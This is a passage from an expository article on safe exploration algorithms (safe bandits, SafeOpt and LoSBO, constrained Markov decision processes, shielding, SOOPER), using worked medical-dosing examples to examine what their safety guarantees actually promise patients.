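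Another assumption makes learning unrealistically easy. In the model, the noise shrinks in proportion to the effect, so dividing a patient's toxicity by g recovers the full-dose toxicity with the same precision at any dose above zero. A 1% dose is then as informative as a full dose, and the program never has to give a risky dose to learn about toxicity. Real measurements have errors that do not shrink with the dose. If a blood test has a fixed error, dividing by 0.01 makes that error a hundred times larger, so small doses reveal little.

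### Violations in the simulations

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits expected cost, as Pacchiano and colleagues do. They simulated patients by drawing random measurements and weights, and tested ten limits from 0.1 to 1, running each for 10,000 decisions with five random seeds. Their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of decisions at all ten settings. The expected-cost algorithm exceeded it in 23.9% of decisions at the strictest limit and 13.2% at the loosest.

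The expected-cost rate is below one half because the limit restricts the dose of only some patients. With measurements and weights drawn symmetrically around zero, about half of the simulated patients would have a negative expected toxicity and could take the full dose. The rest would exceed the limit about half the time, which gives an overall rate close to the one observed at the strictest limit.

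The comparison confirms that a limit on expected cost does little to prevent individual violations, but it does not show that the expected-cost algorithm malfunctioned. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that a direct comparison is not entirely appropriate, because the two algorithms have different guarantees. The violation rates also do not measure how much benefit was lost by giving smaller doses. The 0.02% is not an estimate of the injury rate in a real clinic, because the invented data followed the assumed model.

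The separate test on real-world data used batteries, not patients. Electric current stood in for the dose, the change in voltage for the benefit, and temperature for the toxicity. The researchers fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated its weights as the truth for the rest of the test. This made the data fit one of the algorithm's main assumptions, so the test could not show what happens when that assumption fails. The researchers say a thorough study in clinical settings still needs to be done.

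### The price of safety

Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that their algorithm's regret grows roughly in proportion to d√T, where d is the number of measurements per patient and T is the number of patients. The average regret per patient for 10,000 patients is therefore about a tenth of the average for 100. The bound does not depend on δ, but a stricter promise can still reduce the benefit to patients. Regret does not include this loss because it compares the program with a policy that knows all the weights and obeys the same constraint. In the example, that policy also gives only 40% of the full effect, so everybody forgoes 60% of the benefit that the expected-cost rule would allow.

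Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best option without any constraint, so their bound includes the price of safety. With K new options and n decisions, Conservative UCB has a regret of at most the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows slowly with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second comes from the constraint. Over a long run, the first term dominates, so the constraint adds little per person. A simpler strategy is to use the baseline until the budget can cover any later loss, but this multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀). That factor is 20 if α is 10% and μ₀ is 0.5. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of the order of K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. Halving the permitted loss doubles this amount.

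Regret against other options is much higher if the total loss against the baseline has to stay below a fixed number, however many people the program treats. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that, in a bandit, this regret can grow in direct proportion to the number of people. The program gets only the result of the treatment it gives, so it has to risk some loss to find out whether another treatment is better. If it can't take enough of these risks, it may keep giving people the worse treatment indefinitely.

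Late results add to the regret. Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm uses each patient's toxicity result before choosing the next patient's treatment, but some side effects take weeks to appear, and a clinic may treat dozens of people in the meantime. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) studies such delays without assuming that outcomes follow a stable pattern. It proves that protecting the baseline's performance raises the lowest achievable regret with or without delays, and that this increase also applies to the part of the regret caused by the delays.

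### When protecting each person stops the learning

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, 2020) require each person's expected outcome to be at least as good as a safe treatment's, given all the information the system has at the time. A person who had the same information and cared only about the expected outcome would therefore have no reason to refuse the treatment. Some earlier methods persuade people to try doubtful options by withholding earlier results. Bahar and colleagues reject this, partly because the system could be liable for what it does.

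The rule still permits some exploration, because the program may draw a treatment at random. In their example, four untested treatments have expected values of 2, 1, −1 and −2 compared with the safe treatment. The program can give the first with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, since

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0.

The program therefore needs promising treatments to test doubtful ones, and it has to use them carefully. If it simply gave the two promising treatments to the first two people and both turned out worse than the safe one, it would have nothing left to mix with the doubtful treatments. It would have to use the safe treatment forever, even if one of the doubtful treatments was the best of all. Bahar and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the best policy is to pair any promising treatment with the most promising of the doubtful ones, provided that the doubtful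 ones have a clear order from better to worse.

Once the program has found a treatment that beats the safe one, it can eventually test all the others, but the tests lower the expected outcomes of later people. Suppose it has found a treatment worth 0.5 points and wants to test one with an expected value of −2. It can give each person the doubtful treatment with a probability of at most 20%, so the test takes five people on average. Each of them has an expected outcome of zero instead of the 0.5 points expected from the treatment already found.

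The protection also ends once the draw is made. The person who gets the doubtful treatment then has an expected outcome of −2, and the fairness of the draw doesn't reduce the injury. Bahar and colleagues recognize that their rule covers only expected values and suggest weighting outcomes so that large losses count for more.

People lose the most under this rule when no untested treatment looks promising. Suppose the only untested treatment has a value drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. There is a 16% chance that it is better than the safe treatment, but the rule forbids anyone from trying it. In Bahar and colleagues' model, a single trial reveals a treatment's value for everybody. The first person would expect to lose 1 point, and each later person would expect to gain 0.083 points, because they would get the treatment only if it had proved better. In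 a group of 300, the 299 later people would expect to gain about 25 points in total.

A real drug needs many trials and affects people differently, so the exchange would be less favorable. But the rule would forbid the trial no matter how many people would benefit. The program could try the drug only if outside evidence, such as animal studies, raised its expected value, or if researchers found a better treatment to pair with it.

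## Adjusting one person's treatment by repeated trials

Some treatments need many trials on the same person. For example, a patient with an implanted spinal stimulator may test dozens of settings before finding a good one. The same patient takes the risk and benefits from the results. But a single bad setting can cause pain or injury, so every trial has to be safe, including those done mainly to gather information.

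Computer scientists call this problem *safe Bayesian optimization*. Ordinary Bayesian optimization finds a good setting in few trials by modeling how the response depends on the setting. The safe version also keeps the response above a minimum in every trial. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of SafeOpt on data that included recordings from rats with spinal injuries.

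Suppose a stimulator has one dial. After each trial, the clinic records a response score, and a setting is safe if its expected score is at least 1.0.

### A curve with a band of uncertainty

SafeOpt models the response with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. The band is narrow near settings that the patient has tried and wide far from them. The *kernel* is a formula for how closely the responses at two settings are related. In a common kernel, the correlation between the responses at two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the *length scale*. The longer the length scale, the more slowly the response changes with the setting.

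Suppose the length scale is one unit and, before any trial, the model predicts a score of 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. An exact measurement of 2 at one setting then changes the predictions as follows.

| Distance from the tested setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Band of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.82 to 2.71 |
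| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | −0.38 to 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 to 2.02 |

Real measurements contain noise, so one trial leaves some uncertainty even at the tested setting, and repeating the trial reduces it. In general, the band is

predicted score ± β × standard deviation.

The safety of the method depends on β. If it is too small, the true curve may lie outside the band.

### SafeOpt step by step

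The algorithm also needs a *Lipschitz constant*, L, which is the most that the response can change per unit of the dial. It works as follows:

1. Start with a safe set of one or more settings that a clinician knows to be safe.
2. Calculate the band at every setting. If an earlier band had a tighter limit, keep that limit.
3. Add a new setting to the safe set if the lower bound at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between them, is at least the minimum response.
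4. Mark the safe settings that could be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
5. Mark the safe settings that could widen the set, meaning those that would make new settings safe if their response were as high as their upper bound.
6. Try whichever marked setting has the widest band, record the response, and go back to step 2.

If the lower bound at dial position 3 is 1.2 and L is 0.5, the program can move

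(1.2 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.4 units

in either direction, so settings from 2.6 to 3.4 are safe. It might next try 3.4. If the lower bound there rises to 1.3, the safe set grows by another 0.6 units, to 4.0. If it rises only to 1.05, the set grows by 0.1. The program therefore takes shorter steps as it approaches an unsafe region.

The widest bands are usually at the edge of the safe set, so at first the program mostly expands the set. Later it alternates between expanding the set and refining its estimate of the best setting. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler algorithm that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler algorithm did worse in simulations because it sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge that led to better ones.

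They also tested the algorithms on film ratings, counting a film as unsafe if the viewer rated it below the overall mean. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe, while an algorithm without a safety rule recommended an unsafe film on its fourth attempt. Across viewers, SafeOpt did recommend unsafe films, but rarely.

Sui and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, every trial in a run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Here one run is one person's treatment, so δ limits the risk that any of that person's trials is unsafe. The person's response curve is fixed, and the probability comes only from noise in the measurements.

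The limit applies to the patient's expected response. This is enough to keep the patient safe if the noise comes from the measuring device, but not if it comes from real changes in the patient from hour to hour.

The original algorithm also uses the same score for benefit and safety, although a setting that produces strong muscle activity may also hurt the patient. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) gives each safety limit its own curve and band, and a setting must satisfy all the limits. This version can also account for outside conditions, such as a robot's battery level, and apply what it learned under one condition to another. It needs at least one known safe setting for every condition that arises, and if there is none, the program has to stop and ask an expert.

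### Better settings beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose that settings from 2 to 5 and from 7 to 9 are safe, those between 5 and 7 are painful, and the best setting is 8. If SafeOpt starts at 3 and its assumptions hold, it will never try 8, however many trials it runs. To count a setting beyond the gap as safe, it would need a lower bound on the response high enough to cover the whole distance. But the same bound would make the painful settings in between count as safe, so the true response cannot be that high. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SafeOpt will find a setting close to the best one it can safely reach from its starting point.

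A clinician who knows of a safe setting on the far side of an unsafe region can include it in the starting set. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) proposes judging safety by the upper bound instead of the lower one, which also lets the program search separate safe regions. However, the program may then accept a setting that is more likely to be unsafe than safe. That risk may be tolerable for a robot that can survive a fall, but it would not be for a patient.

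### The missing proof behind the band

SafeOpt's proof requires a band that contains the whole curve throughout the run. In the original paper, the formula for the multiple is

β = √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)),

where t is the number of the trial, γ measures how much the trials can reveal about the curve, and B limits the curve's complexity. Even if γ is only 1 and δ is 1%, the multiple at the tenth trial is more than 300. With a band that wide, the program would hardly ever leave its starting set.

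Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that all the implementations they know of used a rule of thumb instead, such as a fixed multiple of 2, 3 or 4. This makes the algorithm usable but invalidates the proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiple of 2 to tune the controller of a small drone, and in one experiment none of their 30 trials was unsafe. They acknowledge that a fixed multiple roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. On a bell curve, the chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean is 2.3%. If each trial independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 30 would be 50%.

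To test the fixed multiple, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random curves and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. With a multiple of 2, the curve left the band somewhere in 27% of cases on average. This rate varied greatly between curves, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The test was hard because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which the band had to hold.

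Newer formulas give a much narrower band that still has a proof. Fiedler and colleagues used

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed by the model, and D is a number that the program calculates from the settings tried so far. The remaining difficulty is B, because the formula adds it directly to the multiple. If B is 10, the band extends at least ten standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

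### A number that nobody can supply

B is an upper limit on the curve's *RKHS norm*. An RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) is a family of curves defined by the kernel. The norm measures how large and wiggly a curve is, compared with what the kernel leads one to expect. With the kernel above, a curve that falls from +1 to −1 has a norm of at least 2.3 if it falls over one length scale, and at least 8.1 if it falls over a quarter of a length scale.

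Exact measurements can therefore prove a lower limit on the norm but never an upper one, because the curve might dip sharply between two tested settings. A clinician may know that one turn of the dial never changes the score by more than 0.5, but has no comparable way to know that a patient's norm is below 10. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge into an upper limit. The designer also cannot adjust B by trial and error, because every trial has to be safe from the start.

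They then ran SafeOpt on 100 random curves whose true norm was 10, with 10,000 runs per curve and 20 trials per run. Versions with a proved band used a δ of 1%. The table also includes their own alternative, which does not use the norm for safety.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average curve | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiple of 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
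| SafeOpt, norm limit of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

If each curve is a patient, a norm limit of 2.5 gives an average risk of 0.86%, below the promised 1%, but one patient has a risk of 13%. The fixed multiple has a higher average risk and a higher maximum risk. The paper's most striking result is that the fixed multiple produced 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. This matches the worst of the 100 curves, so it shows how badly the fixed multiple can fail rather than how often it usually fails.

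Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem, because it can keep the program from starting. The program failed to start in 30% of runs with the correct B and in 68% with twice that value. The patients in those runs would be safe, but the program wouldn't find them a better setting.

The length scale can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long, SafeOpt broke the limit even with the correct norm. Their figures for this test conflict, because they report unsafe runs in 12.6% of all cases but in only 9.4% for the worst curve. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the length scale before the first trial and recommend a short one when in doubt, which makes learning slower but safer.

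Later work has largely accepted the criticism. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms still use a fixed multiple, which leaves their guarantees without practical value. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) adds that safety depends heavily on the kernel and its settings.

### Relying only on a limit to the slope

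Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), changes only the third step of SafeOpt. It ignores the band and adds a new setting to the safe set if

measured response − E − L × distance ≥ minimum response,

where E is the largest possible error in a measurement. If the patient scores 1.3 and E is 0.1, the true response at that setting is at least 1.2. With an L of 0.5, every setting within 0.4 units must then have a true response of at least 1.0. This reasoning involves no probability, so if L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty.

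LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next. A poor kernel or a small β can therefore make the search less efficient, but not unsafe. The designer can even change β during a run. In the tests above, LoSBO also found slightly better settings than SafeOpt. However, there is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore properly on some unusual curves.

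The method has a perfect safety record in the table, but the researchers calculated L from the true curve and added 10%, and they knew the limit on the noise because they had generated it. The results therefore show how well the method works with a correct L, and are not independent evidence that it would protect patients. A clinic would first have to find a correct L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether the assumptions hold in each case.

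If L is really 1.0 instead of 0.5, a setting 0.4 units away could have a response of only 0.8. A response that jumps suddenly, such as a muscle spasm that begins at a certain current, has no finite L. Estimating L from the patient's own trials is circular, because those trials must already be safe. A clinic could take L from earlier patients, for example by choosing a value large enough for 99% of them. The guarantee would then apply only to patients whose response is no steeper than that, which would exclude about one new patient in 100.

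E also needs care, because measurements with bell-curve errors have no largest possible error, so the designer has to choose a value that errors will almost never exceed. Fiedler and colleagues also recommend considering an E of twice the largest error, to avoid false alarms when a safe setting gives a measurement below the minimum. In the example, this halves the step from 0.4 units to 0.2. The larger E is also sensible when the "noise" is real variation in the patient, because it keeps both the actual and the expected response at each newly added setting above the minimum.

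### Estimating complexity from the trials

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) is an attempt to keep SafeOpt's band while estimating the norm from the person's own results. The method generates many random curves that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and takes the average plus a safety margin. A neural network supplies a second estimate. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required limit was 5.7 after five measurements, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50, so the method is most cautious when it has the least data.

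PACSBO assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of all the random curves it could generate. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially with few measurements and a very complex curve. They also had not yet proved that the algorithm as a whole is safe.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for an improved method. The method ranks the random curves by norm and uses a value near the top instead of the average. It can also estimate a separate norm for each small region around the tested settings. Responses are often most erratic in unsafe regions, so a single norm for the whole range can make the program too cautious in safe ones.

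In the tests, δ was 1% and the accepted chance of underestimating the norm was 10%. The theorem therefore promises a safe run with probability

0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 89%,

and even this promise has a confidence level of 99%. Among 300 patients, about 33 could receive an unsafe setting at some point without contradicting it. In practice, the method underestimated the norm for only two of 200 random curves. It also tuned a real pendulum's controller in 30 trials without a failure.

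The proof assumes that the patient's norm and the norms of the random curves are independent draws from the same distribution. The researchers generated their 200 test curves in much the same way as the random curves, so the tests do not show what happens when a patient's curve differs from both. Tokmak and colleagues recognize that a real response curve is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, so the 89% is partly a probability over hypothetical patients. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues the work on estimating the norm.

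Tokmak and colleagues reply to Fiedler and colleagues that the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the response can change, and the limit on the noise are usually unknown too, and that estimating the Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. This is true if the patient's own data are the only information. But a clinician can discuss how fast a response might change, compare it with earlier patients and choose a cautious value, none of which is practical for an RKHS norm. For treatments that can injure, the Lipschitz constant is therefore the better basis for safety, provided that the response has no sudden jumps. Every version still needs a safe first setting. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), a newer relative of SafeOpt, also assumes one.

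### Signs that the assumptions are failing

The trials themselves can reveal some errors. Under LoSBO's assumptions, two measurements can differ by at most

L × distance + 2E.

With an L of 0.5 and an E of 0.1, scores at settings 0.4 units apart can differ by at most 0.4. If the patient scores 1.5 at one setting and 1.0 at the other, L or E must be too small, or the response has changed between the trials. In SafeOpt, a measurement far outside the band, even after allowing for noise, is a similar warning. So is a new band that does not overlap an earlier one for the same setting, because they cannot both contain the true response. In each case, the program should return to the starting settings until someone finds the cause. The absence of such warnings is only weak evidence that L is large enough, because the curve may be steepest at settings the patient has not yet tried.

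Some methods widen the band automatically after a violation. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes one that adapts conformal prediction to keep the share of unsafe trials near a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, a patient could have five unsafe trials out of 50. The method needs these violations to correct itself, so it is better suited to trials that risk mild discomfort than to those that risk injury.

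A safe set may stop growing because it has reached a real boundary or because B, L or E is too large. The band at the edge of the set helps to distinguish these cases. If the band is narrow and the predicted response is close to the minimum, the boundary is probably real. If the predicted response is well above the minimum but the lower bound stays below the minimum after repeated trials, the assumptions are probably too cautious. The designer needs new evidence before relaxing them, such as results from similar patients or a more precise measurement, because relaxing them just to make the set grow would defeat their purpose.

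Drift is more dangerous, because the standard algorithm assumes that the curve never changes, but an electrode may shift or the patient's condition may worsen. SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has calculated for each setting, so its safe set never shrinks. A setting that counted as safe in the first week still counts as safe in the tenth, even if recent trials suggest that it no longer is. If the response can fall by 0.01 a day, a margin of 0.2 above the minimum could disappear in 20 days.

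One precaution is to repeat a familiar setting at regular intervals and discard old results if the response has changed by more than noise alone would cause. Another is to include time in the kernel, so that older measurements count for less. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) does this, but its guarantee still requires a known limit on the norm. That limit must now cover how fast the response changes over time as well as how it varies with the setting.

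## Treatments whose effects accumulate over time

When a clinic chooses one drug for each new patient, its decision about one patient does not change the condition of the next. When it treats the same patient repeatedly, earlier decisions do affect the patient's later condition, because drugs build up in the body, organs lose their reserve, and nobody can take back an injection. A dose that is harmless when given can therefore make later harm unavoidable.

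Suppose a long-acting injection raises the level of a drug in the blood by 2 units on the first day and by 8 on the second. The body clears half of the drug in the blood overnight, and a level above 10 is dangerous. A patient who starts at 4 reaches 6 after the injection, which looks safe. The next day, the 3 units left in the blood plus the 8 from the injection bring the level to 11, and no decision made that day can prevent it. For a patient who starts at 2, the same injection peaks at 10, which is within the limit. A program that checks only the level on the day of the injection would approve both injections.

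### States, actions and costs

Computer scientists usually model such problems as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward and a cost for every step. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, which in medicine can be one patient's course of treatment. The designer looks for the policy with the highest

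E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

that satisfies

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step and d is the cost budget.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything from the past that still matters. In the example, it must include both today's drug level and the 8 units still to come.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. It keeps the sums finite when an episode has no fixed end, but it is a poor way to count injuries. With daily steps and a γ of 0.99, a side effect after 69 days counts half as much as the same side effect on the first day. With a γ of 0.9, an injury after 30 days counts 4% as much. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps, which makes more sense for a treatment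 of known length.

### Why a rising penalty comes too late

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a penalty. A *Lagrangian* or *primal-dual* method looks for the policy with the highest

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d).

After each round, it raises the penalty weight λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

Suppose the limit is 10 and a clinic has two policies. The intensive one has an expected reward of 9 and an expected cost of 14, and the gentle one has an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 6. The clinic treats a new group of patients in each round. The weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 for every point of cost above the limit, and falls by 0.05 for every point below it.

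| Round | λ | Best policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Intensive | 14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Intensive | 14 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Intensive | 14 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Gentle | 6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | Intensive | 14 |
| 6 | 0.6 | Gentle | 6 |

The method then alternates between the two policies forever. The average cost approaches 10 over a long run, but every other group of patients has an expected cost of 14. A designer who stopped after round 6 could truthfully report that the final policy obeys the limit. Smaller adjustments don't solve the problem. If λ changed by a tenth as much each time, the intensive policy would go to the first 25 groups instead of the first three.

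Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured these violations in a simulated problem with three constraints. A primal-dual method started from a safe policy, but 66.6% of the policies it went through violated a constraint, or 68.9% when the feedback was noisier.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most penalty methods also act only after a violation. They instead give the program a bonus for staying below the limit, which levels off so that the program does not become too cautious. At one setting, the program earns a bonus of 0.63 when it is predicted to stay 1 point below the limit, and 0.95 when it is predicted to stay 3 points below. This makes learning smoother, but their theorem applies to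 the policy that training eventually reaches, so it does not guarantee the safety of patients treated during training.

### Making sure there is a way back

Instead of penalizing violations, a program can check before each action that a safe continuation will still exist afterwards. In the injection example, the way back is to stop injecting. A patient who starts at level x can safely have the injection if

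(x + 2)/2 + 8 ≤ 10,

which means that x can be at most 2. This calculation requires a reliable limit on how patients respond. If the second-day rise could be anything from 7 to 9 units, the program would have to plan for 9, and only patients with none of the drug in their blood could have the injection.

*Shielding* makes this check for every state in advance, using a model of the possible responses. The program starts with all states that are not dangerous in themselves. It deletes any state in which every available action might lead to a dangerous or deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. During treatment, the shield blocks any action that might lead out of the remaining states.

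The state "level 6, with 8 units to come" is removed because the next level would be 11. The state "level 4, with nothing to come" remains because waiting is safe, but the shield blocks the injection there. If the disease also becomes dangerous when the drug level falls below 3, waiting is unsafe too, because the level would fall to 2. The patient would then need another option, such as a half-size injection, which would give levels of 5 and then 6.5.

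A shield is certain to protect every patient if its model includes every possible response. But formal verification proves only that the program is safe in the model. If a patient who starts at 2 clears a quarter of the drug overnight instead of half, the level will reach 11 despite the shield.

A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe action with a safe one just before the program carries it out. According to As and colleagues, designers can add a filter to almost any learning program, but the filter can make exploration arbitrarily poor. For example, if the program keeps proposing 8 units of a drug and the filter keeps cutting the dose to 5, the program may never learn that 6 units would be safe and more effective.

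### Keeping track of each patient's total

Some harms, such as damage from repeated doses of a toxic drug, add up over a course of treatment. A CMDP limits only their expected total. An *almost-sure constraint* requires every patient's actual total to stay within the budget with probability one.

A policy can respect such a constraint only if it takes account of what the patient has already suffered. Designers therefore add the remaining budget to the state:

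budget left tomorrow = budget left today − today's cost.

Sauté RL, a method that Wendl and colleagues cite, extends the state in this way. Two patients with the same symptoms may then get different treatments because one has 8 points left and the other has 1.

The program also needs a figure for the largest possible cost of each action and of the treatment that follows. Suppose the budget is 10 points and a patient has used 4. After today, the patient needs ten more days of standard care, each costing 0.2 points on average and at most 0.5. To be certain of staying within the budget, the program has to reserve 5 points, so today's action can cost at most 1. If it planned with averages, it would reserve only 2 points and allow an action that costs 4.

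Adding the budget to the state does not supply these largest costs. If the program has to learn them from patients, some patients will exceed the budget before it has done so. If costs have no upper limit, as when they follow a bell curve, no reserve is large enough, and the designer has to accept some δ above zero.

### Switching to a fallback policy

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues published SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). It also keeps track of the cost so far, but it uses an expected value for the cost still to come. It starts with a cautious fallback policy from a simulator or past records and then repeats these steps:

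1. From all the data so far, learn a model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction.
2. For each state and action, estimate the cost of taking the action now and following the fallback policy afterwards. Add a penalty for uncertainty at each step.
3. Use the learned model to train a new policy in simulation.
4. Try the new policy in the real world. Before each action, add the estimate from step 2 to the cost so far. If the sum is below the budget, take the action. Otherwise, switch to the fallback policy for the rest of the episode.

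Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, ignoring discounting. An action with a pessimistic remaining cost of 5.5 gives a total of 9.5, so the program takes it. One with a remaining cost of 6.5 gives 10.5, so the program switches to the fallback policy. If 2.5 of those 6.5 points are a penalty for uncertainty and more data halves that penalty, the total falls to 9.25 and the program takes the action. The program can therefore try more actions as it learns.

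In step 3, a simulated episode ends as soon as the program would switch to the fallback policy. The new policy then gets the lowest plausible reward the fallback could earn from that point, so it learns to avoid the switch when it can safely do better. The policy also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because data from those states reduce the penalties.

ActSafe, an earlier method by As and colleagues, separates learning from treatment. Its first stage uses whichever safe policy would be most informative, even if that policy does the patients little good. It aims for the highest reward only in the second stage. SOOPER pursues learning and reward at the same time, and Wendl and colleagues prove a limit on the total reward lost over all episodes.

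ActSafe also shows how quickly uncertainty accumulates in long treatments. It accepts a new policy if the highest plausible cost of a known safe policy, plus an allowance for the difference between the two, is within the budget. Consider a 30-day treatment with a daily cost of at most 1, in which the new policy shifts each day's outcome by 1% of the noise's standard deviation. The allowance assumes that each day's change could affect the cost of all 30 days, so it comes to about

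30 × 30 × 0.01 = 9 points.

This is nearly the whole budget of 10. For a 60-day treatment, the same daily change would need an allowance of 36 points.

### What the theorem promises a patient

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used during learning satisfies the CMDP's limit. Here δ is the chance that the true model lies outside the program's set of plausible models, not the chance that a patient exceeds the budget.

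Suppose every patient has used 4 points of a budget of 10, and the program is considering the action with a remaining cost of 5.5. The action itself adds no points and has two equally likely results. After a good result, the fallback policy would add 3 points, and after a bad one it would add 8. The average is 5.5, which gives an average total of 9.5. This is within the budget, so the program takes the action. If the result is bad, the program switches to the fallback policy immediately, but the patient's total still reaches 12. Half of the patients therefore exceed the budget.

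The same example reveals a gap in the proof. After a good result, the total under the fallback policy would be only 7, so the switching rule lets the program spend almost 3 more points on other actions. If it raises these patients' total to 9.9, the average over all patients becomes

(9.9 + 12)/2 = 10.95.

This breaks even the limit on expected cost, although the model is exactly right and the program has followed the rule. The proof uses the forecast from the previous step to bound the cost of switching. That forecast averages over good and bad results, but the program switches only after the bad ones. ActSafe avoids this because it evaluates a complete policy before the episode starts. SOOPER could avoid it by requiring the total to stay within the budget after every plausible result, which would have ruled out the action in the example.

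The theorem's other assumptions are also demanding. The designer must know how sharply the patient's response can change and must supply an upper limit on its RKHS norm, the same number that nobody could supply for SafeOpt. The required penalty for uncertainty can be enormous. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a γ of 0.99, four measurements in the state, a noise level of 0.1 and a band of three standard deviations, the penalty weight is about

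99 × (1 + √4) × 3/0.1 = 8,910.

An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 9 points to the estimated cost.

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and they treat the penalty weight as an adjustable setting. The theorem therefore does not fully cover the version of the method they test.

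### Tests in simulators and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated robot tasks. They trained the fallback policies in simulators that differed from the test conditions, for example in the length of a pole the robot had to swing upright. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and did at least as well as any competing method that stayed within the limit. In separate tests, it remained safe when the researchers added random errors to its actions, although the theorem assumes a different kind of noise. But each measured cost was normally an average over 128 episodes, so the results do not show how many individual episodes exceeded the limit.

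The choice of fallback policy affected how fast the program learned. In a navigation task, one version braked whenever an action looked too risky. It stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback policy could already approach a similar goal. For a patient, stopping all treatment is comparable to braking, while standard care is a fallback that also treats the disease.

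The researchers then used SOOPER to drive a real remote-controlled car around three tires to a goal. In five repetitions, it earned roughly twice the reward of its fallback policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit. The cost of a collision depended on the car's energy, so a gentle bump counted little toward the limit. This is sensible for a toy car, but in medicine the designer would have to decide which injuries are minor enough to count so little.

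The researchers could also return the car to the start after each episode. A hospital can start again with a new patient, but that patient's body may respond differently, and SOOPER is built on the assumption that the dynamics are the same in every episode. Wendl and colleagues name limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

### Zero violations, on average

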